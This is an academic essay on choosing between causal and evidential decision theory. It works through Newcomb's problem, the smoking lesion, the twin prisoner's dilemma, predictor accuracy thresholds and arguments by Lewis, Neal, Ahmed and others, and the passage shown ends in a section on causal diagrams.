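# Choosing a Decision Theory: Whether It Is a Rational Question, and Why Causal Decision Theory Seems Obviously Correct

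## Newcomb's problem and the two ways of calculating

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and wants, mostly without asking whether the wants are decent or the beliefs well founded. The orthodox view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is that under uncertainty an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected value by the agent's own judgment. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about how to calculate that expectation. In causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent picks the act with the best expected causal consequences, while in evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent picks the act that would be the best news. A deeper disagreement is about whether anyone can rationally choose a decision theory at all, since any standard for choosing well already looks like a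 decision theory. CDT is a good test case because, in its simplest form, it strikes many people as too obvious to need a defence.

### Acts, states and outcomes

A walker finds a mushroom and wonders whether to eat it. It may be a paddy straw, which is delicious, or a death cap, which is deadly. This example, from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, has all the parts of a decision problem. Her acts are eating the mushroom and leaving it. A state is a way the world might be that the agent is unsure of and that helps determine the outcome of each act. Here the two states are that the mushroom is a paddy straw and that it is a death cap. The outcomes are a good meal, death and, if she leaves the mushroom, hunger. Utilities measure how much she wants each outcome, and here they are +1, −100 and −1. Credences are her degrees of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her credence is 0.8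 that the mushroom is a paddy straw and 0.2 that it is a death cap.

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the credence in the state that would produce it. Eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, while leaving it has an expected utility of −1, whatever kind of mushroom it is. So she should leave it, even though it is probably safe to eat.

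Utilities need not correspond to money or pleasure. One standard way to assign them uses gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. People also need not calculate expected utilities when they decide. Joyce (2005), in *Decision Theory*, treats maximising expected utility as a way of assessing what a decision procedure produces, and an agent can do well by that standard without having heard of it.

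If one act is better than another in every state, decision theorists say that it dominates the other. Sometimes that is enough to justify choosing it without any weighting, but not always. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam and takes "I will pass" and "I won't pass" as her states. Studying wastes an evening whether she is going to pass or fail, so not studying dominates. The argument is clearly bad, because studying changes her chance of passing. Suppose her credence in passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't, and her utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying and −2 for failing without studying. If we weight the utilities by her credences given each act, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has −0.6.

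Everyone agrees on the diagnosis, which is that her states were not independent of her acts. But "independent" can mean two things. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning that she did the act would not change her credence in the state. It is causally independent if doing the act has no influence on it. In the exam case, as in most everyday cases, the states are independent of the acts in neither sense, so nobody has to say which sense matters.

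### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb thought up a case where the two tests give different answers, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied her and forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The contents don't change after that, and the agent knows all of this.

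| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's original problem had two opaque boxes and gave no accuracy figure, only the agent's "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, make one box clear so that the problem is easier to explain, and set the accuracy at 90 per cent so that they can calculate expected values. Both changes are now common. We also assume that the agent cares only about the money, and that twice the money is worth twice as much to her.

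EDT weights each outcome by the agent's credence in the state conditional on her doing the act:

V(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × u(A and S)

Here Cr(S | A) is her credence in state S given that she does A, u is the utility of doing A in that state, and Σ means adding up over all the states. With a predictor who is right nine times in ten:

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

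By this reckoning one-boxing wins by a mile.

CDT uses a formula that looks almost the same:

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × u(A and K)

The Ks are states that her act cannot affect, and Cr(K) is her plain credence in each, with nothing conditional about it. This is David Lewis's version from 1981, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets it out. Strictly, each K is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. In Newcomb's problem the forecast is all that varies between them. Let p be her credence that the million is in the box:

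U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 whatever the value of p, even if the agent is sure that the box is empty or sure that it is full. Lewis thought that the evidential calculation, by contrast, amounted to "managing the news" about matters the agent can't control.

There are other ways to write the causal formula. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed weighting outcomes by the probability of a conditional such as "if I were to take one box, it would contain a million". Since taking the box doesn't put money in it, that probability is just the probability that the money is there. This approach is harder to apply when an act's outcome depends on chance. If nobody tosses a coin, for example, it may be neither true nor false that it would have landed heads. Lewis and Brian Skyrms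 avoided this problem by building the causal facts into the states. All these versions give the same answer to Newcomb's problem.

The answer depends on how the states are chosen. Schmidtz and Wright draw a second table for the same problem, with the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing now pays $1,000,000 in the first column and nothing in the second, two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. If the first column has a probability of 0.9, one-boxing looks clearly better. A causal decision theorist will reject this table for the same reason that everyone rejects the student's, which is that its states depend causally on the act. The prediction has already been made, so the agent's choice now makes it right or wrong. An evidential decision theorist thinks the first table repeats the student's mistake, because its states depend probabilistically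 on the act.

The 0.9 in the EDT calculation must be the agent's own credence, given everything else she knows, and the predictor's track record doesn't automatically supply it. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) discusses a case in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Her choice gives her no further evidence, so EDT favours two-boxing too. EDT also requires the percentage of one-boxers whom the predictor identified, which need not be 90 even if 90 per cent of the people marked as one-boxers went on to one-box.

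### How good the predictor has to be

Not very. Write R for the accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. EDT favours one-boxing when

R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. Collecting the terms in R gives 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, so R > 0.5005. The two theories conflict above that figure, which is barely better than chance. Below it, both favour taking both boxes.

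The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two prizes. Lewis (1979) worked out in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that it is (1 + r)/2, where r is the small prize divided by the large one. Cutting the large prize from $1,000,000 to $10,000 therefore raises the threshold to 0.55. In Lewis's version, the predictor need not be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, because only the average of the two accuracies, as the agent estimates them, has to exceed the threshold.

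Nozick presumed in 1969 that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were 60 per cent accurate, and he thought near-certainty was crucial to the puzzle. Neal thinks many people would still take one box. Both are guessing about other people's behaviour. But Neal rightly points out that anyone who takes one box at 95 per cent accuracy because the expected return is better has the same reason to do so at 51 per cent, which should make one-boxers uncomfortable.

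### The same structure without a predictor

In the 1950s, when it became widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers, tobacco companies promoted the idea that a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke. Smoking does cause cancer, but philosophers still use the false hypothesis as a thought experiment, usually called the smoking lesion. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a numerical version. Let smoking add 1 to utility and cancer subtract 10, so smoking without cancer is worth 1, neither is worth 0, both are worth −9, and cancer without smoking is worth −10. An agent who believes the gene story might have a credence of 0.8 in cancer given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. The evidential value of smoking is then −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7, and that of abstaining is −10 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = −2, so by EDT she should abstain. By CDT she should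 smoke, because smoking is better by 1 whether or not she has the gene. Most people who hear the story side with CDT here, or at least find it strange to give up a pleasure in order to avoid learning something. Defenders of EDT reply that a realistic agent would already feel the craving, which is her evidence about the gene. Smoking adds no further evidence, so the two conditional credences become equal and EDT favours smoking too. This "tickle defence" requires the gene to work through a desire that she can notice. Where it succeeds, it removes the disagreement from this example but not from the one about the boxes.

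The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with another person. Police hold two partners in separate cells. If both confess, each serves five years. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. If both keep quiet, each serves one. Each cares only about their own sentence. Confessing is better by three years if the partner confesses and by one if the partner is silent, so it dominates, and by CDT each should confess. Now suppose the partners are alike, so that each has a credence of 0.8 that the other will decide the same way. Confessing then has an evidential value of −5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = −4, and silence has −1 × 0.8 − 8 × 0.2 = −2.4, so by EDT each should keep quiet. (With these sentences, the theories disagree once the credence exceeds two thirds.) Nozick had already described the extreme case of two near-perfect twins. Lewis went further and argued that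 the dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. If the prisoners are paid in money, so that each may take $1,000 and each gets a million if and only if the other declines the thousand, the payoff table is the one above with "my partner declines" in place of "forecast: one box". A partner who resembles me serves as a rough predictor of my choice. Lewis concluded that it is rational to take the thousand however close the resemblance. He also thought the equivalence answered the complaint that Newcomb's problem is too far-fetched to learn from, since prisoner's dilemmas are common. That last step is a bit quick, because the theories conflict only if a person treats their own choice as good enough evidence about the other's. Lewis granted that where this fails, both theories favour taking the thousand.

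### Naive causal decision theory

The causal calculations so far all use the simplest version of CDT, which this report calls naive CDT. It has three features. First, the agent applies CDT to the single act in front of her. Second, she uses the credences about the states that she held before she began to deliberate. *Egan and Agents*, a paper defending EDT, describes this as the agent not updating on her own action. Third, she treats the act as an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it and only its effects change.

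"Naive" here means simple, not foolish. Neal writes of the "naive use" of both theories in much the same sense, while defending two-boxing in every realistic version of the problem. The obvious contrast is with deliberational CDT, in which the agent treats her own inclinations as evidence before she calculates. If she notices that she is inclined to take both boxes, she should become more confident that the opaque one is empty. This refinement doesn't change the answer in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead for any value of p, but it can change the answer in problems where no act dominates.

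### Three questions

"What should one do in Newcomb's problem?" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often slide between them.

One is which act is rational for an agent who is standing in front of the boxes. The formulas above address that.

Another question is which disposition, or which decision procedure, it is best to have. The answers can differ even for a single theorist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a causal decision theorist can advise people to cultivate a disposition to one-box before any predictor examines them, since that may cause a favourable forecast, and still hold that one-boxing itself is irrational. Chappell gives an example in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, adapted from Derek Parfit. Tom visibly carries out his threats, however much it harms him. He straps on a bomb and demands that his neighbour Joe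 shine his shoes. Joe complies, then takes a pill that makes him, just as visibly, ignore threats whatever the consequences. Tom now leaves him alone. One day, through a mental glitch, Tom threatens him anyway, Joe ignores it, and the bomb goes off. Chappell concludes that taking the pill was sensible and ignoring the last threat was disastrously foolish. Anyone who thinks that an act is rational whenever the best disposition produces it has to say that Joe acted rationally at the end. Some people accept this kind of conclusion, often because one-boxers tend to leave richer.

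The remaining question is which theory of rationality is true, meaning that it correctly states what makes an act rational. A true theory might still be a poor one to consult, because the calculations could take too long or somebody could be paying people not to do them.

Suppose an agent asks which theory she should use. Adopting a theory is itself an act whose outcome depends on how the world is, so she has another decision problem and needs some way to rank the options. Say the predictor has already filled the boxes, and she has an hour to commit to either EDT, which will lead her to take one box, or CDT, which will lead her to take two. By the evidential formula, committing to EDT is worth $900,000 and committing to CDT $101,000. By the causal formula, committing to CDT is worth $1,000 more than committing to EDT. These are the same results the formulas gave for the boxes themselves,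 so choosing between theories doesn't settle which formula is right. Nozick had identified the difficulty by 1974, when he went through readers' letters for *Scientific American*. In Gardner and Nozick, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, he observes that the trouble is how to compute the probability of each payoff for a given individual, and whether the differing conditional probabilities belong in that calculation at all.

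If she commits herself before the predictor examines her, her commitment can affect the forecast, and the causal formula may well favour committing to one box. But she would still be relying on the causal formula, and she would need a reason to use it.

The word "use" causes the trouble. An agent who asks which theory is true is not obviously choosing an option for its payoff, just as someone who asks whether there is a largest prime is not. She wants arguments, and the main argument for causal decision theory is very short.

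## Why taking both boxes seems beyond dispute

The million is either in the opaque box or it isn't. Either way, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only the opaque one, so she should take both.

The argument uses no credences, so she can follow it without estimating how good the predictor is. It applies even if the predictor is infallible, though some people think she is then simply choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal decision theorist replies that someone who takes one box is then certain to get the million, but would still have got more by taking both.

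### What the argument needs

The step from "better in each case" to "better" is valid only if the states are independent of the acts, though it looks like plain logic. The student who decided not to study relied on it when they weren't independent. The formulas from the previous section show why independence matters. If one act has a higher value than another in every state, and we average both rows of the table with the same weights, the first act must have the higher average. CDT always uses the same weights for both acts, namely the agent's unconditional credences in states that she can't affect. EDT lets the weights differ. With a predictor who is right nine times in ten, the full box gets a weight of 0.9 in the one-boxing row and 0.1 in the two-boxing row, so two-boxing can have the lower average even though it is better in every column.

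Everyone therefore accepts the argument when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. The dispute is about whether causal independence is enough. A causal decision theorist thinks it is, because the point of acting is to bring about good things. An evidentialist thinks the two-boxer has repeated the student's mistake. Dominance can't settle this, since the two sides disagree about when it applies.

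The argument also assumes that the predictor would have made the same forecast whatever the chooser did. In *Is there a cost to two-boxing in Newcomb cases?*, Alexander Pruss (2010) imagines Tamara, who takes both boxes. If the forecast would have been the same either way, she would have got less by taking one. But if it might have been different had she chosen differently, Pruss suspects that her choice helps to explain the forecast, and that a causal decision theorist should then count this as a kind of influence and take one box. It is plausible that the forecast would have been the same, since the predictor filled the box before Tamara chose, but this is an extra premise.

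Anyone who accepts the argument for taking both boxes must also accept it in the twin prisoner's dilemma, as Lewis did. In the version with money, two exact twins who reason by dominance each get $1,000, although each was certain that the other would choose as she did. Paul Christiano comments under a forum post called *Why one-box?* that the reasoning applies word for word to a prisoner's dilemma played against a mirror. By that reasoning, the player does better by defecting whether the reflection cooperates or defects.

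Nobody should defect against a mirror in a prisoner's dilemma, and CDT doesn't imply that they should. My reflection moves because I move, so my choice causes its "choice", whereas I have no contact with a twin in another cell. Christiano expects this answer and asks why causal connection should matter so much. In both cases I can be certain that I won't be the only one who defects. The two-boxer needs a reason to treat the cases differently, and the rest of this section presents arguments meant to provide one.

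### The friend behind the boxes

Nozick imagined a friend sitting behind the boxes who can see into the opaque one but isn't allowed to speak. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she hopes you will take both boxes. She hopes so even more if the opaque box is empty, because you would otherwise go home with nothing. You know she would advise taking both even though she can't tell you, so it seems you should.

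Pruss uses this friend to explain in general what CDT is for. The friend, Fred, wants only what is good for you and knows everything except what you will choose and what your choice will cause. Ideally, you would make whichever choice Fred would be most pleased to hear about. Usually you can't tell which one that is, and picking the one most likely to please him can be a mistake. Suppose there is a 51 per cent chance that option A is better than option B by 1 and a 49 per cent chance that it is worse by 1,000. A is more likely to please Fred, but on average it is worse by about 489, so B is the sensible choice. In Newcomb's problem you don't have to estimate anything, because Fred prefers two-boxing whatever he knows. Dominance is the special case in which his preference is obvious.

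This is probably the most persuasive version of the case for two-boxing, because we normally think it wise to defer to someone who shares our aims and knows more than we do. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that taking one box stops being a sign that the million is there once you know what is in the box. Your friend already knows, so the two of you face different problems, and the right answer to hers needn't be the right answer to yours. The reply is consistent, but it awkwardly implies that you should ignore advice even though you know exactly what it would be and that it comes from a better-informed friend.

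The philosopher John Pollock tried to make this look absurd with a case in which the information costs money. Suppose the predictor relies on a gene, and after the forecast someone unexpectedly offers you a genetic test for $500. Whatever the result, you will then take both boxes. Pollock concludes that you should take both boxes now and keep the $500. Neal agrees, and argues that EDT would recommend paying for the test in a similar case about smoking, which seems clearly irrational to Neal.

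Whether an evidentialist would buy Pollock's test depends on what she already believes. Suppose her credence that the million is there, given that she pays for the test, is p. Testing and taking both boxes is then worth $1,000,000p + $1,000 − $500 to her. Taking one box untested is worth $900,000 if the predictor is right nine times in ten. So she buys the test only if p is above 0.8995, which might be the case if she was already almost sure that she would take one box. If p is 0.5, she would turn down the test even if it were free.

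An agent who follows EDT may even pay to stay ignorant. In a variant called Optional Newcomb, the experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1, and the predictor has already predicted both whether she will pay and which boxes she will take. She knows that if she sees the contents she will take both boxes, and that the opaque box is then probably empty, so by EDT she should pay. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) describe the case in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, but don't think it is very damaging to EDT. When she pays, she regards her later two-boxing as a mistake, and a dollar is a cheap way to prevent it. By CDT the information is worthless, because an agent who follows CDT will take both boxes whatever she sees.

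Fred also raises a problem if determinism is true. What happened before your choice then settles it, so Fred already knows what you will do. Given what he knows, one of your options is impossible, so it makes no sense to ask how pleased he would be to hear that you had taken it. Pruss concludes that a causal decision theorist has to disbelieve determinism, which is a lot to require for a choice about boxes.

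### Managing the news

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper named the two quantities that the formulas calculate. An act's *value* is how much you would welcome the news that you had done it, and its *utility* is how effective it is at getting what you want. They argued that only utility should guide choice. Lewis made a similar point in 1981, complaining that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational" because it favors avoiding bad news even when that does nothing to prevent the bad outcome.

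Isaacs and Levinstein think that Lewis was right about EDT, but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it. An evidentialist can naturally reply that to find out how well she would do by taking one box, she should look at the situations in which she takes one box, and in most of those the box contains a million. Some other theories also recommend taking one box, but not because doing so would be good news. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent considers what would follow if her decision procedure gave a different output, including wherever the predictor has modelled that procedure. Under cohesive decision theory, she should do what she would have wanted, at the start of her life, to bind herself to do. So taking one box doesn't by itself show that someone is managing the news.

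In their own case, kidnappers privately toss a fair coin to decide whether to free John (heads) or torture him (tails). First he spends two rounds in a cell with a light that shows red or green. In each round, the probability of red is 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it is certain to show red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory after the first round, and he is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees red. Should he pay?

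Obviously not, since the coin has landed and paying can't turn it over. But if John is someone who pays, a red light is weaker evidence of tails, because he may have rigged it himself in a round that he has forgotten. The effect is easiest to calculate in a refined version of the case, where one round's light is bright and the other's is dim, in random order, so that he never has the same experience twice. Say he sees a dim red light. If he pays and the coin landed tails, the dim light had a 0.9 chance of being red if it came first and a 0.99 chance if it came second, which averages 0.945. If he pays and the coin landed heads, the chances are 0.1 and 0.19, which average 0.145. His credence in torture, given that he pays, is therefore

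0.945 / (0.945 + 0.145) ≈ 0.867

The probability of torture is 0.9 given that John doesn't pay, and 0.033 lower given that he does. A fall of that size is worth a couple of dollars to anyone who would give $100 to escape torture, so according to EDT, John should pay.

The kidnappers torture half of the people who pay and half of the people who don't. John's payment only adds red lights, which makes each one less alarming. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to a migraine sufferer who is glad to learn that she once paid for random false alarms, because today's alarm is then weaker evidence of a migraine. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT, since John's evidence comes from the choice itself and no earlier inclination can replace it. The case also works if John has a twin instead of memory loss. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that EDT's verdict would plausibly change if an act had to still look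 best on the supposition that one has chosen it, but they reject this requirement because it sometimes rules out every option.

This is a better argument against EDT than anything in Newcomb's problem, because it is hard to find any sense in which people who pay do well. It gives much less support to two-boxing. Someone could accept everything that Isaacs and Levinstein say about John and still take only one box, since FDT recommends both that John keep his money and that people take one box in Newcomb's problem.

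### Desires that fit the facts

Another way to explain why causes matter is to derive CDT from a more basic idea about desire. *Aptness and means-end coherence* (Williams 2022) starts with the example of a painful massage. People don't want the pain for itself, but they pay for the massage because of its benefits. How strongly it makes sense to want something as a means depends on how good things would be if you had it. Williams, following Andrew Bacon, calls this its actual value. A desire is perfectly apt if its strength equals the actual value of the thing desired. Its inaptness is the square of the difference between the two, and the inaptness of a set of desires is the sum of these squares.

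Newcomb's problem makes a good illustration if we count in thousands of dollars. If the box is full, the actual values of taking one box and taking both are 1,000 and 1,001. If it is empty, they are 0 and 1. The evidentialist's desires for the two acts have strengths of 900 and 101. Compare them with desires of 500 and 501:

| | Inaptness if the box is full | Inaptness if the box is empty |
|---|---|---|
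| Desires of 900 and 101 | 100² + 900² = 820,000 | 900² + 100² = 820,000 |
| Desires of 500 and 501 | 500² + 500² = 500,000 | 500² + 500² = 500,000 |

The evidentialist's desires are further from the truth whether the box is full or empty. This is a dominance argument about desires instead of acts, and a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti makes it general. If a set of desires isn't a weighted average of the possible actual values, then some set that is such an average is closer to the truth in every possible world. If the weights are the agent's credences, these averages are the expected utilities of CDT. The desires of 500 and 501, for example, belong to a causal decision theorist who thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty. The theorem shows only that the weights must be some set of probabilities. To show that they are the agent's own credences, Williams adds the premise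 that credences are whatever plays this role in a rational agent's practical reasoning.

The argument is elegant, but its definition of actual value already contains the causal assumption. It uses a counterfactual, defining the actual value of taking one box as how good things *would be if* I were to take one box. Williams acknowledges that other definitions support other theories. If we instead use the indicative conditional and ask how good things *are if* I take one box, the same proof supports a non-causal theory.

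To see how this could work with the boxes, suppose the two possibilities are that the predictor is right and that it is wrong. If it is right, taking one box is worth 1,000 and taking both is worth 1. If it is wrong, they are worth 0 and 1,001. The evidentialist's desires of 900 and 101 are now the averages of these values, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so no rival pair beats them in both cases. A causal decision theorist who is 90 per cent sure that the box is empty has desires of 100 and 101, which 500 and 501 now beat in both cases.

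These are the columns of Schmidtz and Wright's second table, which causal decision theorists reject. Williams has shown that CDT follows from a causal idea of what an option is worth and a plausible way of scoring desires. This gives evidentialists who don't already accept that idea little reason to adopt it, and Williams doesn't expect to persuade a determined sceptic. But Bacon has proved that the standard form of EDT never amounts to averaging an actual value that is independent of the agent's credences. Anyone who thinks there must be such a value has a reason to reject standard EDT.

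### Predictors who could exist

In the August 2026 paper, Neal thinks the debate has lasted so long because people argue about a nearly magical predictor. Ahmed called Newcomb's problem science fiction that no real person will ever face. Neal responds by describing a predictor who needs only statistics, money and a willingness to act unethically.

This predictor sorts people into sixteen categories using four yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 centimetres tall and has a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. It learns how many people in each category take one box by tricking a sample into believing that they face the real problem. Suppose 80 per cent of people belong to a category in which 5 per cent take one box, and the other 20 per cent belong to one in which 55 per cent do. If the predictor forecast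 the majority choice for each category, it would correctly identify 73 per cent of the one-boxers and 89 per cent of the two-boxers. To make these rates equal, it can forecast one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger one. Its accuracy is then 77 per cent for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, which is easily enough to make the theories disagree.

Neal's evidence that this would work is mostly common sense, since nearly every habit varies between groups. There is also a little data from 1992, when the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem after a long series of prisoner's dilemmas. They found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have identified 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. They picked the rule after seeing those 40 people's choices, so it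 would probably be less accurate for other people.

The predictor's accuracy isn't enough to settle the agent's credence that the forecast is right if she can work out how the predictor treats her category, as the philosophy graduate student could. If she doesn't know her category and has no other relevant information, her credence should equal the predictor's accuracy. Real people know a great deal about themselves, so Neal also calculated the effect of private information. With a predictor who is right 70 per cent of the time, someone with a private trait that only a fifth of people share might have a credence of about 0.56. That is much lower, but EDT still recommends one box.

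The theories can conflict without anything fantastic happening. To argue for taking both boxes when they do, Neal starts from the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke. Neal then changes the story to avoid the tickle defence. Everyone wants to smoke equally, and the lesion works by making people adopt a decision rule that recommends smoking. The agent has no craving to notice beforehand, so smoking really is bad news about whether she has the lesion. Neal thinks she should smoke anyway, because she either has the lesion or doesn't. Ahmed considers this kind of lesion absurd, since it would also have to promote smoking among people who had never heard of it. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone has heard of it.

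The next step is what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem. Here the predictor makes one forecast for a whole population. If most people in it would take one box, every opaque box gets a million, and otherwise none does. The participants know that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80 per cent or 20 per cent, but not which. Someone who starts out undecided between these and thinks of herself as typical will update on her own choice. If she takes one box, her credence that one-boxers are the majority becomes

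(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By EDT, taking one box is worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000, so one-boxers expect to end up much richer than two-boxers do. But within any one population, everybody has the same amount in the opaque box, which means the two-boxers always get $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

This is the best part of Neal's paper, and I suspect it will move some people who are unmoved by the original argument.

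It isn't decisive, though, because the link between one-boxing and wealth reappears when we compare populations. Most one-boxers live in populations where one-boxing is common, and those are the rich ones. Neal concedes the equivalent point about the prisoner's dilemma. If people always play against members of their own group, and some groups are more cooperative than others, cooperators can do better on average than defectors. Neal answers that nobody can choose which group they belong to.

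In the last step, Neal returns to the standard problem and imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and many other ways. A predictor with access to library records or bowling scores is right 80 per cent of the time, and nobody in the town knows quite why. Neal argues that if you knew exactly how your choice was connected to the forecast, you would see that you should take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible connection, you should also take both when you don't know which one is real. But this is the dominance argument again, with causal histories as the states, and an evidentialist will reject it for the same reason as before. The series of cases does make evidentialists say where they stop agreeing. Neal guesses that they must stop at the altered smoking lesion, where abstaining looks rather odd.

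Neal describes another case that is uncomfortable for EDT, this one about voting. A selfish but conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate, while most conscientious people are conservatives. She takes her own decision to vote as evidence that other conscientious people will vote, but not as evidence about anyone else. Under EDT, she should stay at home, because her voting would be evidence that her opponents are turning out. Under CDT, she should probably stay at home too, but only because voting takes time and one vote hardly ever matters.

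### When the predictor has to simulate the chooser

Many people are most tempted to take only one box when the predictor is almost never wrong. Neal doubts that statistics could ever predict choices with, say, 99.99 per cent accuracy, because a person's choice may depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil. To be that accurate, the predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts in detail. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, the simulation would be conscious, and someone deliberating about the boxes couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulated one.

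That changes the causal calculation. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put a million in the real box. Neither act dominates, so she has to weigh them. With a credence of one half in each possibility, one-boxing is better by

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

So CDT itself recommends one box. If the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, Neal finds that she does best by taking one box with a probability of about 0.9998 and both boxes otherwise. On average, this earns her eight cents more than always taking one box.

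The result holds only if the simulated chooser cares what happens to the real one. Neal accepts that otherwise CDT goes back to recommending both boxes. The result also requires functionalism to be true. If a simulation could be accurate without being conscious, Neal would treat it like the statistical predictor and take both boxes, however good its record. Neal also admits that it is hard to say whether a model could be too accurate to count as mere statistics but not accurate enough to be conscious. FDT would have its best chance of beating CDT in that middle ground. Neal treats artificial agents separately, because a predictor could copy a program exactly and it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two minds or one.

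### Dominance turned against the two-boxer

Ahmed has a case, which he calls Newcomb insurance, where causal decision theorists seem to violate dominance themselves. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the clear box is empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are:

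| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, both theories recommend betting "right" once she has chosen her boxes, because that bet gains $5 on average and the other loses $5. But in both columns, the first row is $50 worse than the fourth, and the third is $50 worse than the second. So whichever boxes she takes, betting "right" leaves her with a dominated plan. Ahmed concludes that "you could have done better" is no special objection to EDT, since it applies to causal decision theorists too.

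Neal replies that no statistical predictor could set this problem. A causal decision theorist who compares whole plans will keep changing her mind. As she leans towards taking both boxes, she becomes more confident that the predictor forecast this, which makes taking one box look better. As she leans towards one box, the opposite happens. Her final choice is effectively random, so the predictor can't forecast it. A predictor who simulated her could forecast it, but Neal finds that both theories would then recommend taking one box and betting "right", for an expected payoff of about $125.

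This may be right about which problems could really arise, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on CDT holds that a decision theory should cover all possible decision problems, including unrealistic ones. By that standard, it isn't enough to show that Ahmed's problem would be very hard to set up.

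## The picture of choice as a free act on a fixed past

Someone choosing between the bus and the train treats the past as settled. She takes the timetable, the weather and the money in her pocket as given. She sees her choice as open, and assumes that only its effects vary with it. Naive CDT turns this picture into a formula. Two-boxers rely on this picture whenever they point out that the million is either in the box or it isn't.

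There are two ways to understand what would happen if someone acted differently, and only one fits the picture of choice as a free act on a fixed past. Gallow (2023), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, imagines two people on top of a tall building with no safety net below. One tells the other, "If you were to jump, you would die." The other replies that she has no death wish, so if she were to jump, there would be a net. Both seem to be right. The first speaker holds the conditions on the ground fixed and asks what jumping would cause. The second holds her own character fixed and reasons back to what must have been true before she jumped, which philosophers call backtracking. Causal decision theorists want the first reading, because the fact that people like her only jump when there is a net is no reason for her to jump.

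### Cutting the arrow into the act

Causal diagrams in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl make the first reading precise. Each variable is a node, and an arrow means that one variable directly influences another. Newcomb's problem needs four variables and two routes:

disposition → act → payoff

disposition → forecast → payoff

The disposition is whatever the predictor detected in the agent. It influences both the act and the forecast, which is why they usually match. Neither the act nor the forecast causes the other.

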